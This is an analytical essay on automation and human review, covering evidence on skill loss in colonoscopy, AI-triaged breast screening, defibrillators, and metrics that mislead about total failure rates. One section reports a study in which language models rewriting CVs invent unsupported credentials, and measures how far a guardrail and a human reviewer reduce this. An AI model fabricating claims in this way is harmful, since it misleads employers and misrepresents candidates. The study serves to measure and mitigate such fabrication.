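Complacency, rarity and an uneven mix affect how people handle the cases in front of them. Over time, people who rely on automation may also lose abilities they would need without it, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators.

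The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 at each centre to give doctors time to get used to the system.

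Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study measured how often doctors found adenomas, and nobody knows how many they missed. If they missed the same proportion as before, the share of patients with adenomas must have fallen by about a fifth. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower that share, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged.

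Other differences are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The largest falls also occurred at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

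The examinations with AI leave the cause uncertain too. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without it but still below the original 28.4%. In randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Lost skill could have cancelled that benefit, but so could a change in patients or a heavier workload, either of which would lower detection on days with and without AI.

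Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, asks whether doctors with decades of experience had lost ability or only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, which gives some support to a change of habit. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's highlights might search less on a day without them, but recover quickly if the AI were removed permanently.

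A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline after doctors stopped using AI altogether. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

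| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rates differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared after the team adjusted for differences between doctors. The three of them with the lowest initial rates did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last period, which raised the group's average. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval extends to a fall of about five percentage points, so the study makes a large decline less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

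Everyone went through the periods in the same order, so a general change over time could have hidden a loss of skill. But Pedersen and colleagues had one advantage over the Polish study, because they could observe the doctors after the AI was removed. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. In a published reply to critics, he and two colleagues described the Polish work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

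Learning with AI doesn't necessarily weaken people either. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI performed better independently than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily account for the result.

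### Too many cases for the reviewer

Osmani also suggested that the Polish doctors were busier. People who keep all their skill can still fail more often if cases arrive faster than they can examine them.

In the simplest model, a reviewer can examine K cases a day, n cases arrive, and no case can wait until tomorrow. The reviewer fails on a share q₀ of the anomalies they examine and on all those they never reach. If n is larger than K and the reviewer picks cases at random, then:

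**q = 1 − (K / n) × (1 − q₀)**

In one handover, automation passes 460 cases to a reviewer, including 100 anomalies, and makes 10 silent errors. The reviewer can examine exactly 460 cases and misses 20% of the anomalies. Together they let through 30 anomalies in 1,000 cases, 10 from the automation's silent errors and 20 that the reviewer misses.

Suppose the designers make the automation more cautious. It passes on the 10 anomalies it used to close wrongly, but also 450 more harmless events. The reviewer receives 920 cases and can examine only half. Of the 110 anomalies, they examine 55 and catch 44. The chain has no silent errors left, but 66 anomalies get through instead of 30.

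Making automation's failures obvious, as Bainbridge advises, therefore helps only if somebody has time to examine the cases moved from s to p. When the reviewer is already busy, extra false alarms push real anomalies out of the queue. Sorting the queue could prevent much of the damage. If the automation ranked the 460 original cases ahead of the new ones, the reviewer would still catch 80 anomalies, and the total would stay at 30.

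An average workload can also hide the problem. If half the days brought 230 cases and the other half 690, the average would still be 460. But the reviewer could examine only two-thirds of the cases on the busy days, which would contain three-quarters of all anomalies. A quarter of all anomalies would therefore go unexamined, doubling q from 20% to 40% and raising the total failure rate from 3% to 5%. Faults that tend to occur together, such as those after a power cut, would have this effect.

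Real reviewers may hurry through every case instead of leaving some unreviewed. Modeling this requires measuring how the failure rate changes with time per case. Removing the automation would not solve the problem, since the same reviewer would face all 10,000 events and could examine fewer than one in 20.

### Practice without automation

Regular practice without automation seems a natural defence against lost skill, since pilots can fly by hand and doctors can switch off a detection system. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI turned off. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately.

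They offer no trial of this remedy, and the Polish results give a reason to doubt it. Doctors there already did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations (47%) without AI. If detection fell because they lost skill, that much unaided work did not prevent the loss. If it fell for another reason, the study provides no evidence of a skill loss that practice could prevent. Deliberate practice with feedback might still work better than ordinary examinations without AI.

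Van de Sande and colleagues also argue that losing some skills is acceptable. A doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths may spend more on exposing every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider the loss unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when automation is absent or wrong. In the example of 1,000 anomalies, those abilities include handling the 80 hard cases every day and all 1,000 during a breakdown.

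When automation lowers the total failure rate, turning it off so that people can practice on real cases raises the failure rate for those cases. Practicing in a simulator avoids this, provided its cases resemble the ones people will have to handle.

### Planted cases

Airports use another method to keep screeners alert. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a fake gun, knife or bomb to the image of an ordinary bag, and the screener learns afterwards that the threat was not real. These added images make targets less rare and give screeners feedback that real work seldom provides.

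Laboratory results suggest that a few extra targets are not enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses of rare targets. These included having two people search together, forcing people to respond more slowly, and adding common targets alongside the rare ones. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, but it also increased false alarms.

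Those false alarms are consistent with people mainly becoming readier to say that a target is present. That change is worthwhile only if the extra detections justify the extra false alarms, which is harder when targets are very rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. If a burst of planted cases made radiologists flag one more healthy woman in every 100, about 10 more women per 1,000 would face needless tests. Even if the radiologists had been missing 30% of cancers and now missed none, they would find only about one more cancer per 1,000 women.

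Planting enough cases to make cancer common would also take a lot of work. With 3.5 real cancers per 1,000 women, a hospital would have to add about 107 planted cancers to bring the share to 10%. Bringing it to 50% would take 993, which would nearly double the number of cases radiologists read. Planting cases in short bursts would take fewer, but the effect would have to last through the ordinary work that follows.

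The time spent reading planted cases could instead go to a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve cancer detection over double screening, in which two people examine the images. A hospital that already has a second reader therefore has little reason to replace them with planted cases.

Rewards may help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger one.

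## What happened to total failures when automation was put in front of people

Complacency, lost skill and rare targets can all raise the human failure rate. Researchers have to count the failures of the whole chain to learn whether these effects outweigh the gains from automation, and few studies do. The Polish colonoscopy study, for instance, did not count missed growths. Breast screening allows a better count, because many of the cancers it misses are found before the next screening.

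### Breast screening with one reader or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), Swedish researchers tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second reader. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or screening with an AI system called Transpara (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

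The system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10, 7.2% of the total, went to two radiologists, and nearly all the rest went to one. A person looked at every scan, so the AI couldn't close a case by itself. The closest equivalent to a silent error was a cancer scored 9 or less that the only reader missed and a second reader would have caught.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The final count comes from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table sets it beside the earlier results:

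| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers as a share of known cancers | 19.5% | 26.2% |

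(The counts of interval cancers follow from the published rates.)

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 76 more cancers and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. Interval cancers fell from 93 to 82, but chance could explain that difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so in a group of this size the true effect could be anything from about 33 fewer interval cancers to 17 more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly succeeded. The phrase "fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is true of the count, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

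The last row of the table looks better, and its difference is statistically significant. It is the closest to the total failure rate, T. But the researchers knew about a cancer only if screening found it or it surfaced within two years, so finding more cancers at screening increases the total they divide by. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its rate would have been 93 out of 431, or 21.6%. About two-thirds of the fall from 26.2% to 19.5% would therefore have appeared without any reduction in interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so the rate per 1,000 women is the safer comparison.

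The 76 additional detected cancers went with only 11 fewer interval cancers, probably because most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. The next screening might have found some of them, and others might never have caused harm, in which case they were not anomalies. Hernström and colleagues report that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. There were also 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, but no increase in the lowest-grade ones. This suggests that the AI mainly led to earlier detection, although later screening rounds would have to confirm it.

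Counting interval cancers can also overstate how many cancers the readers missed. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Some of the others were probably invisible or had not yet developed, so no reader could have caught them.

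### The same radiologists, sorted scans

Lång and colleagues' paper is an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, and it divides the AI group by how many radiologists read each scan:

| | Women | Cancers found | Women recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, two readers | 40,024 | 203 | 817 | 24.8% |
| AI, score of 10, two readers | 2,875 | 208 | 416 | 50.0% |
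| AI, score of 1 to 9, one reader | 36,815 | 36 | 440 | 8.2% |
| AI, all women | 39,996 | 244 | 861 | 28.3% |

(The last row includes 306 women whose scans the AI could not score.)

The share of recalled women who had cancer fell by two-thirds, from 24.8% to 8.2%, for scans with one reader, and doubled for scans with two. Neither change is strong evidence of a difference in skill, because the same 16 radiologists read for both arms of the trial, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which arm to read. The difference comes mainly from how the scans were sorted, which left 72 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the double-read group and one per 1,000 in the single-read group.

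These figures cover only the cancers that readers found. Calculating a miss rate for each group would also require the number of interval cancers, broken down by risk score. In earlier retrospective studies of the same software, between 87% and 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, compared with 45% of interval cancers. This suggests that the AI also tended to give lower scores to the cancers that radiologists missed, although some of those cancers may not have existed when the scan was taken.

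The trial supports a causal claim only about the whole package, which had several parts. Radiologists could see the risk scores, and on scans with a score of 8 or more the AI also marked suspicious areas, which they were to look at after reading the scan unaided. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected fewer false alarms when radiologists knew cancer was unlikely, and fewer missed cancers when radiologists knew it was likely.

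Sorting alone only removes readings, so it can hardly account for 76 more cancers. Those must have come from the marks and scores, from some other change in how the radiologists worked, or from chance. Sorting probably causes few missed cancers, however. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about 23 in a group the size of the AI arm. About 15% of the cancers found in the interim analysis were in scans with a single reader. If the same share of the second reader's extra cancers is in such scans, dropping that reader there would miss only three or four.

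Nothing in the trial suggests that the radiologists got worse as it went on. The AI group's lead in detection was 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers were learning to work with the system and trusting it more. From the two reports, the lead among the last 26,000 women works out to almost 60%, but that is roughly 94 cancers against 59, so the change could be due to chance. Lång and colleagues also warn that readers may come to rely on the AI too much.

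The overall gain may hide a weakness in finding invasive lobular cancers, which are often faint on a mammogram. Radiologists with AI found 31 of them, compared with 40 for radiologists without it, though this difference could also be due to chance. The results may differ elsewhere because the trial used one AI system and one make of scanner in southwest Sweden, where the radiologists were mostly experienced and recalled few women.

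### Implanted defibrillators and ambulance crews

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator can automatically detect a dangerous heart rhythm and give a shock to end it before anyone calls for help. When it works, the ambulance crew never sees the case. Crews therefore see fewer cardiac arrests that begin with ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that a shock can stop, and a shock is no use in a larger share of the arrests they do see.

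*Implantable cardioverter-defibrillators have reduced the incidence of resuscitation for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2012) estimated this reduction in the Dutch province of North Holland. The researchers compared attempted resuscitations in 2005–2008 with those in 1995–1997. They also collected data from the implants of 1,972 patients, which had delivered 977 shocks, 339 of them for life-threatening rhythms. Only some of those 339 episodes would have led to a resuscitation attempt, and the researchers estimated that the implants had prevented 81 arrests with ventricular fibrillation, with a range of 39 to 152.

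The last column below adds the prevented arrests back in, to show what crews would have faced without implants:

| Attempted resuscitations per 100,000 people a year | 1995–1997 | 2005–2008 | 2005–2008 without implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 21.1 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| Other rhythms | 12.2 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| All | 33.3 | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| Share with ventricular fibrillation | 63% | 47% | 49% |

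The crews' cases did become harder, but mostly for reasons other than the implants. The share of arrests with ventricular fibrillation fell by 16 percentage points, and the implants account for less than two of those points. The Dutch cardiologist de Groot writes in *Implantable cardioverter-defibrillators in non-ischaemic cardiomyopathy* (2023) that the spread of implants has reduced the chance of finding a shockable rhythm at resuscitation. In North Holland the implants did reduce that chance, but only slightly.

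The rest of the change has no agreed explanation. Implants explain about a third of the fall in ventricular fibrillation (between 16% and 63%), but they don't explain why arrests with other rhythms rose by more than half. Koster, the study's senior author, calls the possible mechanisms "only guesses without much solid evidence" in Medical Xpress' *Implantable defibrillators lead to decrease in cardiac arrests* (2012).

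The study did not report survival, but an example shows how the change in cases could affect it. Suppose crews save 32.4% of patients with ventricular fibrillation (a Dutch figure for shockable rhythms from about 2006) and 5% of the others (an invented figure). They would save 22.4% of all patients with the 1995–1997 mix of cases and 18.0% with the 2005–2008 mix, even though the survival rate within each group stayed the same.

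Without implants, the later figure would have been 18.4%. In this example, the implants lower the crews' survival rate by 0.4 percentage points but prevent about 0.8 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Deaths still rise between the two periods, from about 26 to 30 per 100,000, because arrests with other rhythms became much more common. Someone who compared only the two totals might conclude that implants had failed.

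*Resuscitation with an AED* reports that the survival rate for shockable cardiac arrests in the Netherlands rose from 32.4% to 49.5% between 2006 and 2014, as police, firefighters and bystanders made more use of automated external defibrillators. These portable devices can deliver a shock before the ambulance arrives. The rise in survival is associated with their use but may have other causes too. At North Holland's rate of 17.4 arrests per 100,000 people, the increase would mean about three fewer deaths per 100,000 a year, several times the effect of the implants in the example.

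One reason is that implants cover few of the cases. They removed about 3% of the arrests that crews would otherwise have tried to treat, so p was about 97%. Doctors give implants to people at high risk, but de Groot notes that most sudden cardiac deaths occur among the far larger group at low risk. The count of resuscitations probably also understates what the implants do, because some of the other 258 life-threatening episodes might have killed people before anyone could try to revive them.

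The best evidence on deaths comes from trials of patients who receive implants. *Evolving use and indications for implantable cardioverter defibrillators* (de Groot, 2018), by the same cardiologist, cites large randomised trials in which implants reduced mortality among people whose hearts pump weakly. These trials support a causal claim about those patients, but not about deaths in the whole population.

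Observational figures are harder to trust. *Early ICD implantation following out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* compared 959 Swedish cardiac arrest survivors who left hospital with an implant with 2,046 who left without one. After adjustment for measured differences, those with implants died or had another arrest at 0.38 times the rate of the others. An implant should help people less if their first arrest had a non-shockable rhythm, but the apparent benefit for them (0.18 times the rate) was at least as large as for people with a shockable rhythm (0.42 times). This could be chance, since the intervals overlap, or it could mean that doctors gave implants to people who were already more likely to live.

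### False claims in rewritten CVs

In some office tasks, language models now do much of the work and a person checks the result. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) tested two protections in a system that rewrites a candidate's CV to suit a job advertisement. The anomaly here is a claim that the original CV does not support, such as an invented certificate.

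One protection was a guardrail, an instruction telling the model not to add unsupported facts. The other was a human reviewer who corrected the text before the next step used it. Takano ran each version of the system 60 times, on ten invented CVs with two job advertisements each:

| | False claims per CV | CVs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.80 | 97% |
| Guardrail only | 0.92 | 50% |
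| Reviewer only, before review | 6.88 | 97% |
| Reviewer only, after review | 2.82 | 75% |

The reviewer corrected none of the CVs that the model had written under the guardrail, so the falls from 6.80 to 0.92 and from 6.88 to 2.82 come from two separate systems, not successive stages of one chain. Takano leaves testing the guardrail and reviewer together to a later experiment.

The results still show that the guardrail and reviewer together would leave at most 0.92 false claims per CV, as long as the reviewer added no errors. That is a third of what the reviewer alone let through, so the guardrail would be worth having in front of the reviewer even if the reviewer then caught nothing.

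A closer prediction needs the reviewer's failure rate on what the guardrail leaves. This rate varied with the type of claim:

| Type of false claim | Before review | After review | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or contact details | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Skills and credentials on a list of traps | 47 | 14 | 30% |
| Altered claims | 94 | 34 | 36% |
| Dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 45% |
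| Other new claims | 244 | 111 | 45% |
| All | 413 | 169 | 41% |

The guardrail left 55 false claims in 60 CVs, and 40 were "other new claims", a type the reviewer often missed. That type was already the most common without the guardrail, so reweighting the reviewer's failure rates for the new mix raises the overall rate only from 41% to about 42%. At that rate, roughly 0.4 false claims per CV would remain after review.

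That prediction could easily be too low. The new claims a model makes despite an explicit instruction not to may be subtler than those it makes without the instruction, and these types are too broad to show the difference. Half of the CVs would also contain nothing to find, so the reviewer might search less carefully, as radiologists seem to do when cancer is rare.

Takano also equates the 86% fall in false claims with an 86% fall in the burden of review. Corrections would fall from about four per CV to about half of one, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which claims are false and would still have to check every CV. Judged by corrections alone, the reviewer would seem far less useful than before.

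The paper's case for keeping the reviewer rests largely on the worst errors, the invented identities, all six of which the reviewer removed. Six cases are too few to guarantee that a reviewer would catch every such error, since one who missed as many as 46% of them could still plausibly catch six in a row. The CVs written under the guardrail also contained no invented identities, so this result does not show whether the reviewer or the guardrail protects better against them.

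Takano was the only reviewer in her experiment, so she was measuring her own performance. She worked from a list of every true claim in each CV, which a recruiter would rarely have, and followed a fixed order of checks. She once approved a CV without making the corrections, and kept that run in the results. An AI model from another company counted the false claims, and it agreed with Takano on whether a text contained any in 17 of 20 texts. The experiment is good evidence that the guardrail reduced false claims for this model and these CVs. It is much weaker evidence of how other reviewers would perform, and the published counts cover only the first step, before the system writes interview questions from the CV.

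### Sending the doubtful entries to a person

A system can also use disagreement between its parts to choose what a person should check. Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (*EviSearch*, 2026) built one that tabulates 133 facts about each published trial of treatments for a type of advanced prostate cancer. Two AI agents extract every entry, one from the whole document and one through a search tool. A third agent settles the final value, and a separate check compares it with the page it came from. Entries on which the first two agents disagree, or that the check can't reproduce, go to a queue for human review.

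The queue held 15.6% of all entries but 40% of the errors, so p is 40%. The other 60% of the errors are silent.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Search agent alone | 92.27% |
| Whole system, no review | 91.70% |
| Search agent, random 15.6% of entries reviewed | 93.47% |
| Whole system, queue reviewed | 95.22% |

Without review, the whole system was slightly less accurate than its best agent, the search agent. The reason for building the larger system was that it was better at identifying doubtful entries, and a comparison without review would not have shown this advantage.

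The last two rows, however, involved no human review. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would correct every wrong entry in the queue (q = 0), and they describe the result as a bound, not a measurement. If q were 41%, the rate at which false claims survived Takano's review, accuracy would rise from 91.70% to about 93.8%. This shows how much of the reported gain depends on the assumption, but it isn't a forecast, because the tasks are too different.

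The queue's advantage over random checking holds up better. If the reviewer fails at the same rate in both, the whole system does better than the search agent until q reaches about 75%. But entries are in the queue because AI agents disagreed about them, so they may be harder for people too. The reviewer also sees the agents' competing answers, and wrong advice misled the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues.

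The calculation also leaves out the errors a reviewer can introduce. About 73% of the entries in the queue were already correct, and these made up 11.4% of the whole table. The team's automated check had a similar problem. When a version of the system rejected every value the check could not reproduce, 53% of the values lost this way had been correct. If a human reviewer failed to fix 41% of the errors in the queue and also spoiled one in ten of its correct entries, accuracy would end at about 92.6%, barely above the search agent's accuracy with no reviewer.

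## Which stage figures mislead and what to measure instead

An organisation can count alerts, escalations and reviewers' mistakes every day because each leaves a record. Its total failure rate is harder to measure because unnoticed anomalies leave no record. Managers are therefore likely to judge a chain by the figures for its separate stages. But the chain's total failure rate can move in the opposite direction from those figures, rising even when all of them improve.

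### Alert precision

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real. It depends on how good the alarm is, but also on how many anomalies there are to find. Take an alarm that detects 90% of anomalies and goes off for 1% of harmless events. If engineers then prevent most faults at their source, so that anomalies fall from 100 to 10 in every 10,000 events, the alarm's record changes like this:

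| In 10,000 events | 100 anomalies | 10 anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 99 | 100 |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |
| Missed anomalies | 10 | 1 |

Precision has fallen by five-sixths, although the alarm works exactly as before and nine-tenths of the misses have gone.

A manager could restore the old precision by making the alarm stricter, but it would then miss more anomalies. With the original 100 anomalies, an alarm that detected only 50% of them and went off for 0.1% of harmless events would have a precision of 83%, but it would miss 50 anomalies instead of 10.

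Low precision may lead staff to dismiss alerts, because they now investigate 12 for every real anomaly, up from about two. But they have fewer alerts to investigate overall, 109 instead of 189. To find out whether the alarm has changed, an organisation needs to measure the alarm's detection rate and false alarm rate separately.

### The human share of failures

Accidents are often attributed to human error, and the share attributed to it tends to grow as machines improve. *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* cites studies from the 1990s that implicated human error in 70% to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents. It adds that accidents due solely to mechanical failure had fallen markedly over 40 years, while those due at least partly to human error had fallen much more slowly.

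In an invented example, mechanical accidents fall from 60 to 10 and human ones from 40 to 30. The human share rises from 40% to 75%, although people cause a quarter fewer accidents and the total has fallen from 100 to 40. If mechanical accidents then rose to 30, the human share would drop to 50%, even though people caused as many accidents as before.

The aviation categories also raise the share of accidents attributed to humans. An accident counts as mechanical only if nothing else contributed, so if an engine fails and the pilot responds badly, the accident counts as human.

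Data centres show how much such shares depend on which faults automation has already removed. Meza, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability*, examined thousands of incidents at Facebook between 2011 and 2018 in which a network fault had disrupted the company's software. Misconfigurations and software bugs, which they class as human errors, caused 25% of the incidents, and failing hardware caused 13%. These incidents came from faults that automated repair had not fixed, so better automated repair of hardware would raise the human share. Engineers could not determine the cause of another 29%, and if most of those were hardware faults, hardware would be the larger category.

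### Incidents that people had to resolve

A sample that contains only incidents has a similar problem. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, a talk at the engineering conference SREcon, Nash (2024) reported that people had to intervene in 75% of incidents involving automation. Nash runs the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public software incident reports. A keyword search found 459 reports that seemed to involve automation, and closer reading narrowed them to 189.

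If the 75% covers all 189 reports, its 95% interval is about 68% to 81%. This chance error is a smaller problem than the faults missing from the reports. When automation fixes a fault before anyone notices, there is usually nothing to report. Facebook (2020) describes automated repair of this kind for its servers. One tool detects a failure, a second tries to repair it, and a third tries deeper repairs such as reinstalling the software. A technician receives a ticket only after these steps.

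Meza and colleagues report that in one month of 2018, automated repair fixed 99.7% of failures in the network switches that serve single racks, 99.5% in the switches above them and 75% in the core devices that connect data centres. These figures somewhat overstate the automation's benefit. In at least 8.5% of the "repairs", the software only collected details and called a technician. Many of the failures would also have done no harm if left alone, because the network has spare devices and routes.

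To see the effect on Nash's percentage, suppose automation meets 10,000 faults and clears 9,960 before users notice. The other 40 become incidents, and people have to step in for 30 of them, which is 75% of incidents but only 0.3% of faults. If engineers then speed up the automation so that it also clears the 10 incidents that didn't need people before users notice, people will step in for 100% of incidents.

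The keywords included "alert" as well as "self-healing", so an incident could count as involving automation even if the automation was only meant to call a person, who then naturally intervened.

Nash concludes that people remain essential for resolving incidents, and the reports support that. But researchers can't tell from the reports alone how often automation fails, or whether a service would have had fewer incidents without it. They would also need records of the faults that automation cleared and the near misses that people caught. According to InfoQ, the VOID's researchers suggest that near misses are harder to detect, do not trigger a formal incident process, and can embarrass an organisation that publishes them.

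Counting near misses also requires agreement on what counts as one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, but notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed as of July 2025.

### When every stage improves and the total worsens

So far the stage figures have looked worse than the chain. The opposite error is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to investigate. In the next example, automation makes a smaller share of errors on the cases it closes, and people fail on a smaller share of the cases they receive:

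| In 10,000 anomalies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Automation's errors | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 72 of 8,000 (0.9%) |
| People's failures | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 360 of 2,000 (18%) |
| Total failures | 290 (2.9%) | 432 (4.3%) |

Total failures rise by almost half because 1,000 cases have moved from the stage with the low failure rate to the stage with the high one, which is the Will Rogers phenomenon in reverse.

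The figures also show how well each stage handles the 1,000 cases that moved, provided neither stage's performance on the other cases has changed. Automation made 18 errors on those cases before the move. People now make 160, about nine times as many.

### When review helps

Whether to pass cases on therefore depends on how automation and people perform on those same cases. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, state the condition for a model that sends some of its decisions to a reviewer:

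**review raises accuracy only if the reviewer's accuracy on the escalated cases > the model's accuracy on the escalated cases**

Escalation changes nothing for the cases the model keeps, so the gain in overall accuracy is the share of cases escalated multiplied by the difference between the human's accuracy and the model's on those cases. If the human is less accurate than the model on them, overall accuracy falls.

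Yu and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. Their escalation rule sent 44% of 1,208 days to a simulated reviewer. The model was right on 93.05% of those days, so the reviewer had to be right more often than that to improve on the model.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Accuracy of model and reviewer |
|---|---|
| No reviewer | 92.7% |
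| 90% | 91.3% |
| 95% | 93.6% |

A reviewer who is right nine times out of ten makes this system less accurate, because the model's own accuracy on the escalated days was slightly above its overall 92.7%. Those days were not especially hard for the model, since the rule also takes into account how bad a mistake would be. The team assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as doing a review, so the rule escalates any day the model calls safe if the model estimates more than a 1% chance of error.

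The accuracy a reviewer needs to improve on the model can be much lower at other stations. When the team applied the same model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, and a safeguard escalated every day. A reviewer at those stations would need to be right only 17% to 66% of the time to improve on the model.

Accuracy treats all errors alike, so it can also mislead about whether review is worthwhile. A reviewer who was right only 70% of the time lowered the Columbia system's accuracy to 84.2%, but also cut the average daily cost from about 2.6 units (one unit is the cost of one review) to 1.6 by preventing some of the expensive misses. Adjusting the model's threshold to account for the cost of a miss lowered the daily cost further, to 0.6 units, without a reviewer.

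The reviewers in this experiment were equally likely to err on every case. Real reviewers would probably do worse on difficult cases, so their overall accuracy is a poor substitute for their accuracy on escalated cases. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating the latter from audited decisions.

### Improvements that depend on silent errors

In the example where every stage improved, a manager with all the numbers could at least have added them up. Silent errors remove that option. If automation becomes readier to close doubtful cases itself, the record might change as follows:

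| In 10,000 anomalies | Before | After | Does anyone see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases passed on to people | 1,000 | 500 | Yes |
| People's failures | 200 | 75 | Yes |
| People's failure rate | 20% | 15% | Yes |
| Silent errors | 90 | 290 | No |
| Total failures | 290 | 365 | No |

The change adds 75 failures overall, although the visible figures make it look like a clear success. Reviewers have half as much work, fail less often and account for 125 fewer failures. But automation wrongly closed 200 of the 500 additional cases it kept, whereas people would have failed on only 125 of those 500.

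Measures of efficiency are especially likely to mislead. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes AI agents whose work passes through a cheap screening model, which either releases it or sends it to a larger model for review. Screening saves money when it costs less than the reviews it avoids. By that measure, a screen that released everything would score best. Errors that the screen releases never reach the larger model, so the paper calls for checks on the quality of the finished work as well as on the screen.

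### Total failures per unit of exposure

A system has become safer if fewer failures get through per unit of exposure, such as a flight, a patient or a year of a machine's operation. Unlike T, this failure rate also falls when fewer anomalies arise.

Facebook's network shows why it matters whether incidents are counted in total or per device. Rack switches accounted for about 28% of all network incidents, but the company has a great many of them, and in 2017 they caused fewer than one incident per 100 switches. In 2013, a larger type of switch that connects groups of racks caused 1.7 incidents per device, a rate that helped persuade Facebook to replace the older network design.

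The number of incidents can also fall while the total harm rises, because incidents differ in severity. In 2017, 82% of Facebook's network incidents fell into the lowest of three severity classes, 13% into the middle and 5% into the highest, which includes the loss of a whole data centre. With weights of 1, 10 and 100 for those classes, 100 incidents add up to 712 points. If the minor incidents halved to 41 while the most serious rose from 5 to 7, there would be 39% fewer incidents, but the weighted total would rise 22% to 871 points. The weights depend on judgement, so an organisation should publish the count for each class alongside the weighted total.

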